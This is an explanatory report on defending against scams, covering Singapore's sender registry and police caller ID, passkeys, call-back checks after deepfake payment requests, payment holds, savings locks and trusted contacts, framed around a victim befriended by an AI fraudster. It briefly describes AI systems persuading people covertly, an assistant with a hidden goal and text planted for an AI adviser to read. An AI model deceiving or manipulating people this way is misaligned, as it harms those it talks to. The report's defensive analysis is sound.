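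The improvement can't all be attributed to registration. Telecoms companies were due to start filtering scam texts in October 2022, three months before the register became compulsory, and in 2025 the authorities cut off more than 105,000 scam-related phone lines. The difference between texts and calls is better evidence of the register's effect, since calls had no equivalent of a registered name in those years, but it doesn't isolate that effect either.

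Fraud as a whole didn't fall when registration became compulsory. The Singapore Police Force recorded 22,853 scams in the first half of 2023, 68% more than a year earlier. The register also doesn't cover texts from ordinary mobile numbers or messages on Apple's iMessage. Police have seen fraudsters pose as courier companies on iMessage, writing from overseas numbers or random-looking email addresses about a parcel they supposedly couldn't deliver.

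Since July 2024, all Singapore government agencies have shared one registered name, gov.sg. They have sent 391 million texts under it, and 84% of the public recognise it, according to MDDI (2026). No scam text has come from it, but this doesn't count people whom fake officials deceived in other ways.

Phone calls show how large that gap can be. Singapore's telecoms companies began blocking calls from abroad that displayed a local number, and calls from abroad with Singapore's +65 prefix fell by 97%, from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million a year later, according to IMDA. But fraudsters don't need to fake a police number if people expect the police to call from any number. Reports of scams by false officials more than doubled in 2025, to over 3,000, Goh told parliament.

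They did expect it, because officials made genuine calls from many different landlines and mobile phones, as CNA's *Police to use single caller ID 6000 0999 from Nov 2* reports. Since 2 November 2026, the police have used one number, 6000-0999, for all their calls. According to The Straits Times' *Police calls will soon come from a new 6000-0999 number* (2026), telecoms companies block calls from abroad that display this number, and a gov.sg text follows each genuine call. The text usually names the officer and gives a number if the officer wants a call back.

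The main benefit is that people can now reject a supposed police call from any number other than 6000-0999 without listening to the caller's story. The text message may arrive late or not at all, according to The Straits Times' *Can the police’s new 6000-0999 number for calling the public be spoofed?* (2026), so the police want people to rely mainly on the number. They never use the number on WhatsApp or Telegram.

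Other agencies will later get numbers with the same prefix, so people have to remember only one. The government is also working towards a system like North America's STIR/SHAKEN, in which phone companies attach a digital signature to the caller's number, according to MDDI (2026).

### Logging in with a passkey

A fake bank page can collect a password and use it on the real site. A *passkey* replaces the password with a private key on the user's device. The real site sends a random challenge, the device signs it after the user confirms with a fingerprint, face or passcode, and the site checks the signature.

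Singapore introduced passkeys for Singpass, its national login, in July 2026. A Singpass passkey works only on the genuine web address, so users don't have to spot a misspelt one. But text-message codes and other older methods still work, so scammers can use a fake page to tell users that passkeys aren't working today and ask for a code.

Passkeys also do nothing for the many victims who log in properly and pay the fraudster themselves.

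### A deepfake payment request, step by step

On 24 March 2025 the finance director of a multinational company got a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer then called him about a confidential restructuring and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom meeting with deepfakes of the chief executive and others. On 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 to an account the scammers gave him. He became suspicious only on 27 March, when they asked for another US$1.4 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

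An out-of-band check after the Zoom meeting would have gone like this:

1. He ends the conversation with everyone involved in the request, so that nobody can offer to put him through to the chief financial officer.
2. He looks up the chief financial officer's number in a company directory, or in contacts that he saved long before the request.
3. He dials the number himself.
4. He states the amount and the receiving account, and asks whether the chief financial officer wants him to make this payment. A vaguer question about "the restructuring" might get a yes if the company happens to be planning one.
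5. If nobody answers, he doesn't pay until somebody does.

At the second step, he could easily make the mistake of ringing a number from the "lawyer's" email or from the non-disclosure agreement. Another member of the gang will then answer and confirm everything, leaving him more confident than if he had never checked. After a similar fraud, the Singapore Police Force advised companies to ring a number they have verified independently, and not to rely solely on contact details from the same email chain (*International Cooperation Leads To The Recovery Of Over Usd 6.6 Million*, 2026).

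The person checking needs to choose the channel and already know where it leads, because changing the medium isn't enough. The Singapore Police Force (2026) has also told staff to verify unusual instructions with colleagues through a "different medium", such as a phone call. But the fraudsters in this case had already used WhatsApp, a phone call and Zoom, so their story seemed to have support from three media. Some banks make it easier for customers to check through a channel they know. OCBC, for instance, lets them call the bank from inside its app, so they don't have to look for a number.

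The non-disclosure agreement gave the finance director a reason not to ask anyone. A company can deal with this by ruling in advance that staff may always check a payment with the person who supposedly requested it, even under a confidentiality agreement.

In other cases, contact with the real person ended the fraud, but only after the money had gone:

- A businessman sent at least S$4.9 million after a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of Singapore's prime minister. He learned the truth when he contacted the real official whom the fraudsters had used to invite him, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026).
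- A commodity trading firm sent US$6.6 million to a false account after an email from an address with two letters swapped. The real supplier then said that its bank details hadn't changed.
- A chief executive had his company send US$36.3 million after a WhatsApp call from a false chairman. Mothership (2026) reports that he discovered the fraud when he checked with the real one.

In the last case, the chief executive told his chief financial officer to arrange the money. If the chief financial officer had called him back on a known number, the real chief executive would have answered and sincerely confirmed the payment. A check has to go back to the person who supposedly started the request, here the chairman.

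The finance director was lucky, because the police in Hong Kong and Singapore traced and held all his company's money. In the US$36.3 million case, they had seized or frozen about US$20.8 million, according to Fintech News Singapore. In the first half of 2026, Singapore recorded 262 frauds in which someone impersonated a business or a colleague to divert a payment. These frauds cost S$57.3 million, an average of about S$219,000 each. A five-minute phone call before every large payment to a new account is a small burden compared with losses of that size.

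The verification call is still necessary after a video meeting full of familiar faces. In a 2024 case in Hong Kong, an employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million after a video conference in which every other participant was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

### How identity checks fail

Most of these checks identify an account, a number or a device, and someone other than its owner may be using it. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police received 391 reports of fraud through hijacked WhatsApp accounts. The victims got messages from a friend's real account, typically asking for an emergency loan or help with a failed bank transfer. They usually discovered the fraud when they checked with the friend.

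Google has a tool that can catch some account theft. Two friends scan each other's QR codes in person, and if a fraudster later moves one friend's number to another phone, Google's contacts app stops marking that friend as verified. The tool wouldn't help if the fraudster had the friend's own unlocked phone. Goh described people who had verified their Carousell accounts with Singpass and handed them over to scammers for quick money. The verification correctly identified the person who opened the account, but the buyer was dealing with someone else.

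Checks on who is speaking can also fail when one caller transfers the victim to another. In 94.2% of Singapore's cases involving fake government officials, the first caller claimed to be from a bank, another financial firm or a phone company, and asked about a suspicious transaction or an unpaid bill. When the victim denied any involvement, the caller transferred them to a "government official", who accused them of money laundering. To victims who had believed the first caller, the transfer looked like an introduction to a real official.

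Ruth's phone can't detect a change of speaker within a single call, so verifying one speaker must not count as verifying the next. Singapore's officials never transfer calls to the police, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Additional Measures Targeted at Government Officials Impersonation Scams and Phishing Scams* (2025), so anyone there who hears "I'm putting you through to the police" from a supposed official can hang up.

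Gaps in coverage do harm of a less obvious kind. Suppose that a share *c* of a bank's genuine calls carry some mark of verification, and that fraudsters can never get the mark. When a call arrives without it:

odds of fraud after = odds of fraud before × 1 / (1 − c)

The absence of a mark raises the odds of fraud by a factor of only 1.4 if 30% of genuine calls carry the mark, but by a factor of 100 if 99% do. Until nearly all genuine calls are marked, customers will keep getting unmarked calls that turn out to be genuine, and will learn to accept them. A bank that verifies its main call centre but lets branch staff ring from their own mobiles is teaching its customers to trust fraudsters who call from mobiles. A bank that introduces a mark therefore also has to stop making calls without it.

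### An authentic sender can still mislead

Even a perfect check establishes only who sent a message, not whether it is accurate. On the first day of the gov.sg sender name, the police used it to text a scam warning to more than 7,000 people, but addressed them by the wrong names, according to a minister's reply in the Leader of the Opposition's *REASONS THAT WRONG RECIPIENT NAMES WERE SENT OUT* (2024).

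That was an accident, but a genuine company can mislead on purpose. A customer-service assistant with a hidden goal, like those Jiang and colleagues tested, would pass every check in this section because the company did send its messages. So would Ruth's own AI assistant if its operator earned a commission on the funds it recommended. A signature might prove which operator and model wrote the recommendation without revealing the commission.

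Alan doesn't need a stolen identity either. Ruth could look up the county planning office's number and ask whether Alan ever worked there, which might expose that lie. But Alan could have introduced itself as a fellow gardener instead. The fraud group can also register a company, buy a web address, and offer passkeys on its own investment platform, and Ruth's phone would correctly confirm that she had reached the group's website.

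A guardian should therefore block a message that fails an identity check, but shouldn't treat one that passes as safe to act on. If a check confirms that a call recommending a fund is from Ruth's bank, she still needs to ask what the bank earns if she buys.

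## Delaying or locking actions that cannot be undone

If Alan never pretends to be anybody Ruth knows, identity checks won't stop it, and her savings depend on what happens after she tells the bank to pay. According to the Singapore Police Force, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, down from 86.1% two years earlier (Singapore Police Force, 2025).

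Money lost to a scam is hard to recover. Singapore's victims lost about S$410.6 million in those six months of 2026, and the police froze S$97.7 million in the accounts and wallets of scammers and their helpers, equivalent to about 24% of the losses. The frozen money had not necessarily gone back to the victims. A cooling-off delay, a compulsory wait between requesting an action and its taking effect, keeps the money recoverable for longer.

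Some banks explain their delays as a defence against thieves. DBS's *Cooling Period for selected digibank transactions* describes a 12-hour wait during which the bank sends alerts so that customers can report changes they didn't make. Ruth would recognise the change as her own and ignore the alert. The Association of Banks in Singapore describes its members' 24-hour hold as a "cognitive break" for victims like her, who authorised the payment themselves, but the break helps them only if something changes before it ends.

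### What can change while the money waits

A delay can give the pressure time to end, and a frightened person may think more clearly once the caller has hung up. Jane Isay's fraudster kept her on an open line all the way to the bank counter, which would have been much harder if the bank had made her wait until the next day. But William's fake inspectors kept up the pressure for three days. To ensure the pressure stops, Ruth's guardian would have to hold back messages from all recent contacts while a large payment is waiting, since it can't identify which of them asked for the money.

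*New information can arrive.* Ruth might mention the platform to Nina, or another victim might report the account she is about to pay. In a trial in Singapore, police gave banks a list of accounts linked to scams, and for every account on it the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. Alan can tell Ruth to keep quiet, but can't stop a stranger from going to the police. If the chance of something exposing the fraud were 10% each day, the chance over a wait of *d* days would be

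1 − 0.9^d

or 10% after one day, 27% after three and 79% after fifteen.

During a delay, Ruth may become less convinced as Alan's arguments fade from her mind. This would be the delay's most useful effect because nobody would have to reach her, but it depends on how long persuasion lasts.

### How quickly persuasion fades

In September 2026, a median of ten months after their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate the same political positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

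If the AI's effect faded at a constant rate over those ten months, or about 304 days:

daily rate = ln(12.9 / 1.9) / 304 ≈ 0.0063

half-life = ln 2 / 0.0063 ≈ 110 days

share left after 24 hours = e^(−0.0063) ≈ 99.4%

After three days, 98% of the effect would remain. The 1.9 points could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 3.3, which puts the half-life between about 61 and 155 days. Even with a half-life of 61 days, nearly 99% of the effect would remain after one day.

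The rate probably isn't constant. People tend to forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and some of what they report straight after a conversation may be a passing reaction. Two measurements don't determine the shape of the curve between them. Suppose half of the effect had a half-life of three days and the other half faded slowly enough to leave 1.9 points at ten months. That would fit the same data, but only 89% of the effect would remain after one day and 74% after three.

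Follow-ups at other intervals found different rates of fading. A month after the conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, whereas a 110-day half-life would have left 83%. That is good evidence that the effect fades faster early on. But *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found no fading over two months. The AI in that study argued against conspiracy theories, so what people read afterwards may have supported its arguments.

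The shortest of these follow-ups also found that the effect did not fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were and then discuss some of those acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and it was 4.7 about two weeks later. Only 47 people returned for the follow-up. The chatbot also nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation.

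None of these studies measured how much of the effect remained after one or three days. But if the loss in the one-month study came at a steady rate, about 97% of the effect would remain after 24 hours. A short hold therefore has to work mainly by ending the pressure or letting new information reach the person. Ruth's belief is even less likely to fade than those of people in experiments, because they had only one conversation, while Alan can write to her every day of the hold.

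Willingness to donate might fade sooner than opinions do. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a new £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people donated. But this was a new decision, so it is weak evidence of how many people would have cancelled the first donation if it had been held overnight.

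### How long banks and brokers wait

| Rule | What sets it off | Length | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, Singapore | New recipient, higher limit or new contact details | 12 hours | Staff at a branch can make an urgent payment above the limit |
| Half-of-balance rule, Singapore | Most of a large balance leaving within a day | 24 hours, or rejection | The bank, after verifying the payment with the customer |
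| UK payment delay | Reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer | Until the end of the fourth business day | The bank, which must wait no longer than it needs to |
| Russian hold | Recipient's account is on the central bank's fraud list | 48 hours | Confirmation by the customer doesn't end it |
| Further Russian hold, from March 2027 | Customer confirms or repeats a payment that the bank has stopped | Up to 6 hours | The bank, which has discretion over its use |
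| US brokerage hold | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting an older or vulnerable customer | 15 business days, extendable to 55 | The firm, a court or a state agency |

DBS's rule makes it quick to add protection and slow to remove it. If a customer lowers her transfer limit, the change takes effect at once and cancels any pending increase. If she requests a different increase during the 12-hour wait, the wait restarts. Alerts keep going to her old phone number until a new one takes effect, so a thief can't immediately divert them by changing the number. Customers can't opt out. CNA's *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for raising daily transfer limits* (2026) reports a wait of similar length at UOB, and Standard Chartered applied one to new recipients and higher limits in September 2026.

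A twelve-hour delay outlasts most phone calls, but Ruth may learn very little in that time. If she adds Alan's platform as a payee at nine in the evening, she can pay it at nine the next morning, after sleeping through much of the wait. Nina and the bank's fraud team might not have had a chance to speak to her by then.

British banks can delay a payment for longer, but only if they suspect fraud. Before October 2024 they had until the end of the next business day to make or refuse a payment. They can now take up to 72 hours more. A minister quoted in The Independent's *Bank payments could be delayed by three days under new anti-fraud rules* said this would help "break the criminal spell that scammers weave". A near-final draft of the rules, the UK government's *The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024), gave banks until the end of the next business day to establish their grounds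 for suspicion. A bank that does so for a payment ordered on a Thursday can hold it until the following Wednesday.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that a bank's grounds for delaying a payment need an objective factual basis, and that a payment isn't suspicious just because it is unusual. The bank must use the delay to find out whether it should make the payment, for instance by contacting the customer or the police. Because a customer who still trusts the fraudster after a refusal can go to another bank, some firms also wanted to use the delay to talk customers out of paying. The Financial Conduct Authority confirmed that the rules don't prevent this.

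The British rule therefore depends on a guardian noticing the fraud and then, perhaps, being able to argue against it. If Ruth's bank knows nothing about Alan, it may have no grounds for a delay. The Singapore rules give her less time but apply even if nobody suspects Alan.

Russia's 48-hour hold depends on the recipient's account, so nothing the customer says affects whether it applies. According to the regional news site 76.ru, banks will also be able to stop a payment for up to six more hours if the customer confirms it or tries again after the bank has suspended it. That is a sensible time to add a delay, since a persuaded customer will confirm without hesitation, but six hours gives anyone trying to change her mind little time. In Estonia, by contrast, Delovye Vedomosti reported that banks had no legal basis for suspending a suspicious payment, and that a law would provide one.

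The longest of these delays is for American investors. Rule 2165 of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, covers customers aged 65 and over and younger adults who can't protect their own interests. As amended in 2022, it lets a broker hold a suspicious withdrawal or trade for 15 business days. The broker can add ten more if its own review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the case to a state authority. The total is 55 business days, or eleven weeks, which is as long as Alan's whole campaign. The customer's belief could fade noticeably in that time if the broker can also keep the fraudster from renewing it.

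If nobody can convince a scam victim, police in Singapore can similarly order banks to restrict the victim's accounts for up to 30 days, and can extend the order up to five times. They issued only 18 orders in the first year, to protect victims who remained "deeply entrenched" after officers had spoken to them.

None of these rules comes with figures for how many held payments customers cancelled or how many were fraudulent. The closest evidence of an outcome is from Singapore, where scam cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while all scam cases fell by 14.4%. This is consistent with holds on large transfers working. But over the same period, the average loss among victims aged 65 and over rose from S$35,374 to S$42,347, and many other defences also changed.

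Nobody seems to have chosen the lengths of these delays by comparing alternatives. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024), an official review of the government's impact assessment, rated the assessment's treatment of the options satisfactory but said it could have discussed variations on the three extra days.

### Money Lock is a lock

A delay ends after a set time, whereas a lock stays closed until someone takes the steps to open it. Singapore's banks offer a savings lock called Money Lock. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked close to S$49 billion, an average of roughly S$83,000 each. A year earlier, just over 370,000 customers had used it, according to Fintech News Singapore (2025).

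DBS's *Lock your money like you lock your valuables* describes how customers can lock any amount in the bank's app within a few minutes and still earn interest on it. To unlock the money, they have to take their bank card to one of more than 1,200 machines. UOB also requires a trip to one of its cash machines in Singapore, where the money unlocks instantly. UOB customers can lock more than they currently have, so future deposits are protected as soon as they arrive.

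A thief abroad who has stolen Ruth's password can't put her card into a machine in Singapore, however persuasive the thief is. An official statement reproduced by Caproasia (2024) said there had been no reports of phishing or malware scams involving locked money. But the feature was only a few months old then, and people who choose to lock their savings may be more careful than average.

But if Ruth makes the transfer herself, Alan only has to give her a reason to go to the machine. Isay went to two branches for her fraudster. The trip takes time, and Ruth may talk to somebody, but she doesn't have to wait once she reaches the machine.

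The same bank is stricter in Hong Kong, where customers can release locked money only after a face-to-face check for fraud, according to DBS's *Money Safe*. Releasing the money therefore depends on human judgement again, and Alan can coach Ruth on what to tell the clerk.

A bank could also combine a lock with a delay by letting customers lock money immediately but making them wait three days after asking to unlock it. Alan couldn't shorten the wait by persuading Ruth to visit a machine. This would suit savings that she rarely touches, as long as she kept enough money unlocked for an emergency such as a broken boiler.

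### What experiments on waiting have found

The best controlled evidence on short waits comes from bargaining experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing, but people often reject low offers out of anger. *Let Me Sleep on It* (Grimm and Mengel, 2011) found that people accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60% to 80% after a delay of about ten minutes.

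A longer wait doesn't reliably have a larger effect. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015) gave players 24 hours to reconsider. The delay reduced rejections when players bargained over lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they bargained over cash.

Waiting can also matter when an impulse is dangerous. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared American states before and after their laws changed, and estimated that making buyers wait for a handgun reduced gun homicides by about 17%. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so other differences between states could have affected the result.

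These findings suggest that a delay is more likely to help someone like Isay, whom a caller had frightened, than Ruth. Anger and panic subside with time, but Ruth is calm, is fond of Alan, and has been thinking about the platform for weeks.

Evidence from consumer contracts is less encouraging. American law gives people a few days to cancel some purchases, such as those from door-to-door sellers. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) surveyed businesses that must offer this right, and many reported that buyers hardly ever used it. Some buyers were no doubt happy with their purchases, but cancelling also requires people to admit to themselves that they made a mistake and then act on it.

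Singapore's 24-hour hold has the same weakness, because it relies on the customer to cancel. A bank could instead cancel the payment unless the customer confirms it again after the wait. Someone with growing doubts could then stop the payment by doing nothing. This would work less well against Alan, who would remind Ruth to confirm, than against a fraudster who has to move on to the next victim. It would also annoy honest customers who forget to confirm, and some of them would miss a deadline.

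### Choosing the length

A longer wait stops more fraud, but each extra day usually adds less protection and more harm to honest customers. It is worth extending a wait from one length to another if

extra scams stopped × average loss > honest payments held × extra cost of each

The earlier example of a trigger on large first payments flagged about 17 honest payments for every scam. With an average loss of $20,000, each additional percentage point of scams stopped is worth about $12 per honest payment held. The other figures in this table are also invented:

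| Wait | Flagged scams stopped | Loss prevented per honest payment | Cost per honest payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | $240 | $5 | $235 |
| 1 day | 50% | $600 | $100 | $500 |
| 3 days | 60% | $720 | $180 | $540 |
| 10 days | 70% | $840 | $450 | $390 |

Three days is the best of these choices. Extending the wait to ten days would prevent another $120 of losses per honest payment but cost honest customers another $270. If the average loss were $5,000, the loss prevented would be a quarter as large in every row and one hour would be best, just ahead of one day. A bank could replace the invented figures with real ones by randomly assigning flagged payments to different waits and comparing how many scams each stopped.

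The hold should also include hours when the user can get help. A 24-hour hold that starts on a Saturday morning may end before Ruth can reach her financial adviser, so a better rule would require the hold to include at least one full working day.

Honest customers with a deadline can plan around a wait that always applies, but not around a hold that begins when the bank becomes suspicious. DBS advises customers to allow for its wait by adding recipients at least a day ahead. British banks that hold a payment on suspicion have to cover interest and charges that the delay directly causes, such as a late-payment fee, but not the profit from a missed investment.

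Banks need a way to let urgent payments through, but they can't rely on a customer's word that a payment is urgent, because fraudsters say that too. The decision can instead depend on who will receive the money. The bank could immediately release a payment to a hospital or a tax office if it already holds that organisation's verified account details. For everyone else, it could offer to tell the recipient that the payment is waiting and when it will arrive. An honest builder will usually accept the delay. If the recipient insists that the money must arrive tonight, Ruth has a reason to suspect fraud before the payment goes out.

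## Bringing another person into the decision

While Ruth's payment waits, she could talk it over with somebody who has never heard of Alan. Her daughter Nina could help without being cleverer than Alan. Alan hasn't spent eleven weeks asking Nina about her garden, so she has no affection for Alan, and nobody is hurrying her. She may also remember things that Ruth has stopped considering, such as what the savings were for. Susan's financial adviser and William's brother ended those two frauds without reading any of the messages.

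Alan can coach Ruth on what to tell Nina, but Nina then hears its case from someone who can't answer every follow-up question. She could still be persuaded if Ruth believes what she is saying and Nina trusts her mother.

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam. Among those who engaged with the fraudster, people who chose not to discuss the offer with anyone and people who had nobody to discuss it with were both more likely to lose money. This is only a correlation. Someone who already has doubts is more likely both to mention the offer and to back out of it.

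### What the other person sees and can stop

| Form | Who starts it | What the other person learns | Can they block the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion to call someone | The user | Whatever the user tells them | No |
| Helpline | The user | Whatever the caller tells them | No |
| Trusted contact at a US broker | The firm | The firm's concerns and relevant account details | No, but the firm may hold it |
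| Trusted contact at Monzo | The user, when the app asks for an extra check | Limited details of the payment | No |
| Required second approval | The bank | The amount and the recipient | Yes |

A suggestion is the easiest of these to implement, since a banking app only has to display "Talk to someone you trust before you pay". But following it requires Ruth to admit that she might be making a fool of herself. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, between 36% and 43% of each group thought fraud victims were gullible, and victims were only slightly less likely to think so than the others.

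If a customer has named a trusted contact, her broker can talk to that person without her having to start the conversation. American brokers must make reasonable efforts to get the name of an adult they may contact about a customer's account. According to FINRA, the firm may talk to this person about possible financial exploitation, the customer's health, how to reach the customer, and who holds legal authority such as a power of attorney. It can do so before it places a hold on any money. If it places a hold under the rule for older and vulnerable customers, it normally has two business days to tell the contact and explain why.

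The contact has no power over the account. If Nina thinks the platform is a fraud, she can tell the broker and Ruth, but the broker decides whether to hold the money. These rules cover only brokers, so they wouldn't apply to savings in Ruth's bank account.

Monzo, a British bank, lets customers involve a contact when they make a payment. Customers set a daily allowance, and transfers above it require an extra check. They can ask a friend or relative who also uses Monzo to do this check, and the bank holds the payment until it is complete. Monzo's *A trio of industry-first security tools to help stop fraudsters* gives examples of what a contact might know, such as that the customer's phone has been stolen or that no large purchase is planned.

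If the contact objects, the bank tells the customer, who can still go ahead by using a different check, as Monzo's *Trusted Contacts* explains. Monzo's *How to set up and manage Added Security* lists the alternatives as being in a saved location, such as home, or scanning a personal QR code. Customers set up at least two checks but have to pass only one. This design is sensible against a thief who has stolen Ruth's phone, but against Alan it only gets her one honest opinion, which she can overrule by using the location check at home.

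A required approval closes that gap, because the money stays put until Nina agrees. For this to work, the bank should treat silence as a refusal and send Nina the details itself, so that she doesn't depend on Ruth's account of them. Ruth also needs a second approver for when Nina is on a plane, but should be able to use them only if Nina can't be reached. Suppose each would wrongly approve one fraudulent payment in five, independently of the other. If Ruth could ask the second after the first had refused, the chance of getting a yes would rise from 20% to

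1 − 0.8² = 36%

An approver also has to feel free to refuse. The US$36.3 million fraud involved a second person, the chief financial officer, but he was arranging the payment on his boss's instructions.

### How many people have a trusted contact

In a 2024 survey, 42% of American investors said they had authorised a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*. Of those without one, 81% didn't recall anyone asking them to name one, and 49% said they would be willing to. If firms managed to sign up all the willing ones, who are about half of the 53% without a contact, the total would be

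42% + 0.49 × 53% ≈ 68%

A firm can ask for a contact badly and still comply with the rules, because a line on an account form counts as a reasonable effort. A customer who leaves it blank can still open the account. In August 2026 FINRA (2026) asked the SEC, the American securities regulator, to let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact" and to make it easier for a customer to name one person for all their accounts at a firm, but naming someone would remain optional.

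### Calls to a helpline

Singapore's scam helpline, 1799, is open day and night to anyone who wants to check something suspicious. It received more than 220,000 calls between its launch in September 2024 and February 2026, Goh told parliament. By then it was getting about 500 a day, around 85% of them to check a possible scam:

500 × 0.85 = 425 checks a day

For comparison, people in Singapore reported about 93 scams a day in the first half of 2026. The helpline is popular, and people use it as intended.

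The number of calls doesn't measure how much money the helpline saved. Some callers had probably already decided not to pay and wanted confirmation. Others may have lost their money before they rang, or ignored the advice. Goh gave no figure for the losses the line prevented. The Singapore Police Force says police and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026 by intervening with victims, but doesn't say how much of that, if any, began with a call to 1799. To find out, the helpline could record how much each caller was about to send, then ring a sample of them a month later.

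Even a good helpline can only help people who have doubts, and Ruth has no particular reason to check on Alan. A trusted contact suits her better, because the firm can ring Nina while Ruth still has no doubts.

### Whether these measures reduce losses

The best evidence comes from American state laws based on a 2016 model act. Financial Planning's *Financial professionals have slowed the growth of elder fraud cases* explains that these laws let financial professionals halt suspicious payments and also let them contact a trusted person about warning signs, which privacy laws had previously made difficult. The state laws didn't require them to do either.

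States adopted the laws at different times, so *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) compares changes in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't have one yet. Reports to the Treasury of elder financial abuse fell after adoption, as did financial crimes against older people in FBI data. An earlier draft of the paper, *Deputization* (2020), put the fall in suspected cases at 4% to 6%.

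Fewer reports could mean only that professionals were resolving more cases by phone without reporting them. But the earlier draft also found a 4.5% drop in personal bankruptcies, which is harder to explain that way. The laws introduced calls to relatives and payment holds at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

Bank staff can be the second person too, as the head teller was for Jane Isay. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 20% of those who engaged with a scammer said that an organisation had tried to intervene, and 51% of this group lost nothing. That sounds impressive until it is set against everyone who engaged:

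30% engaged and lost nothing / (30% + 23% who lost money) ≈ 57%

People whose bank or shop intervened did slightly worse than average. This doesn't mean that intervening makes things worse, because staff usually step in when a customer is about to hand over the money, and many of the other people had dropped out long before that.

Training seems to help bank employees protect customers' money. AARP, an American organisation for older people, tested a course called BankSafe for six months. Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) reports that trained employees stopped nearly $1 million from leaving customers' accounts, 16 times as much as untrained employees. AARP puts the difference per employee at 12 times, in a study of more than 1,800 staff. Trained staff may have been more likely to notice and record what they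 had stopped, which would exaggerate the effect.

### How fraudsters keep other people out

The simplest way for a persuader to counter this safeguard is to demand secrecy. AARP recounts how a man posing as an official told Linda Samuel to say nothing to her family because it might ruin the investigation. He also said the criminal might work at her bank, which gave her a reason to distrust the teller before they spoke.

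If secrecy fails, a cover story may get the payment past the bank. In 42% of the romance frauds in a British review, victims hid the true reason for a payment when their bank asked, according to the FCA's *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams*. A relative often has more information than a bank clerk to check such a story against. For example, the 74-year-old woman in Singapore who told her bank that she was buying another property might have found it harder to tell a daughter the same story.

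Relatives can still fail to persuade the victim. The FINRA Foundation, which funds research on fraud, found that many repeat victims trust the fraudster more than their own family. If Nina can only advise, she is competing for her mother's trust with Alan, who has been in touch every day. Requiring Nina's approval means Alan has to persuade her as well.

The third way a persuader can counter this safeguard is to supply the second opinion. In the investment chat groups described earlier, planted members vouch for the "mentor", so a cautious newcomer who asks around hears from several apparently satisfied customers. The fake platforms also display invented profits, and some victims receive small payouts at first.

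Five endorsements are strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose a real investor is three times as likely to praise an honest platform as a fraudulent one. Five independent investors who all praise it would multiply the odds that it is honest by

3⁵ = 243

If one fraud group writes all five messages, they will be just as positive whether the platform is fraudulent or genuine, so they shouldn't change the odds that it is genuine.

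Ruth can't tell which members are real, but she can ignore the opinion of anyone she met through Alan or the platform. Her guardian could apply the same rule using only the dates of first contact. The rule would miss a friend of twenty years who has also joined the scheme, received a small payout, and sincerely recommends it. So an adviser should also have no money in whatever they are advising on.

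### Asking a second AI

Ruth might ask a chatbot instead, which is quicker than ringing Nina and less embarrassing. If she pastes in her conversation with Alan, the chatbot will be judging evidence that Alan selected, and Alan may have written parts of it with an AI reader in mind. Two models trained on much the same text are also likely to miss some of the same tricks. For two AI advisers:

chance that both miss a fraud = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it | first missed it)

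If two models each miss 20% of frauds and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if the second model misses 80% of the frauds that get past the first, both will miss 16%, and the second opinion adds very little. A designer can't tell which case is closer to the truth just because the models have different brand names, but can find out by running both on known frauds and counting how many of the first model's misses the second one catches.

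Changing what the second AI reads may help more than changing the model. Ruth's guardian could send it a short form with the amount, the share of her savings it represents, the date of Alan's first message, and whether the financial regulator lists the platform as licensed. The form leaves no room for Alan's arguments. If Ruth writes the question herself, Alan may have suggested the wording, and she can try another chatbot if she dislikes the answer.

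A second AI should therefore count as an independent opinion only if Alan didn't choose the model, the question or the evidence, and if tests show that it catches what the first one misses. Otherwise it is another private warning that Ruth can ignore, like the wardens'. A second AI also lacks Nina's knowledge of Ruth.

### When the trusted person is the problem

Some people steal from relatives who trust them. A broker can delay telling a trusted contact about a hold if it suspects the contact is involved, and FINRA restricts brokers' own staff from becoming a customer's executor, trustee or beneficiary. For the same reason, an approver should be able to stop a payment but never to start or redirect one.

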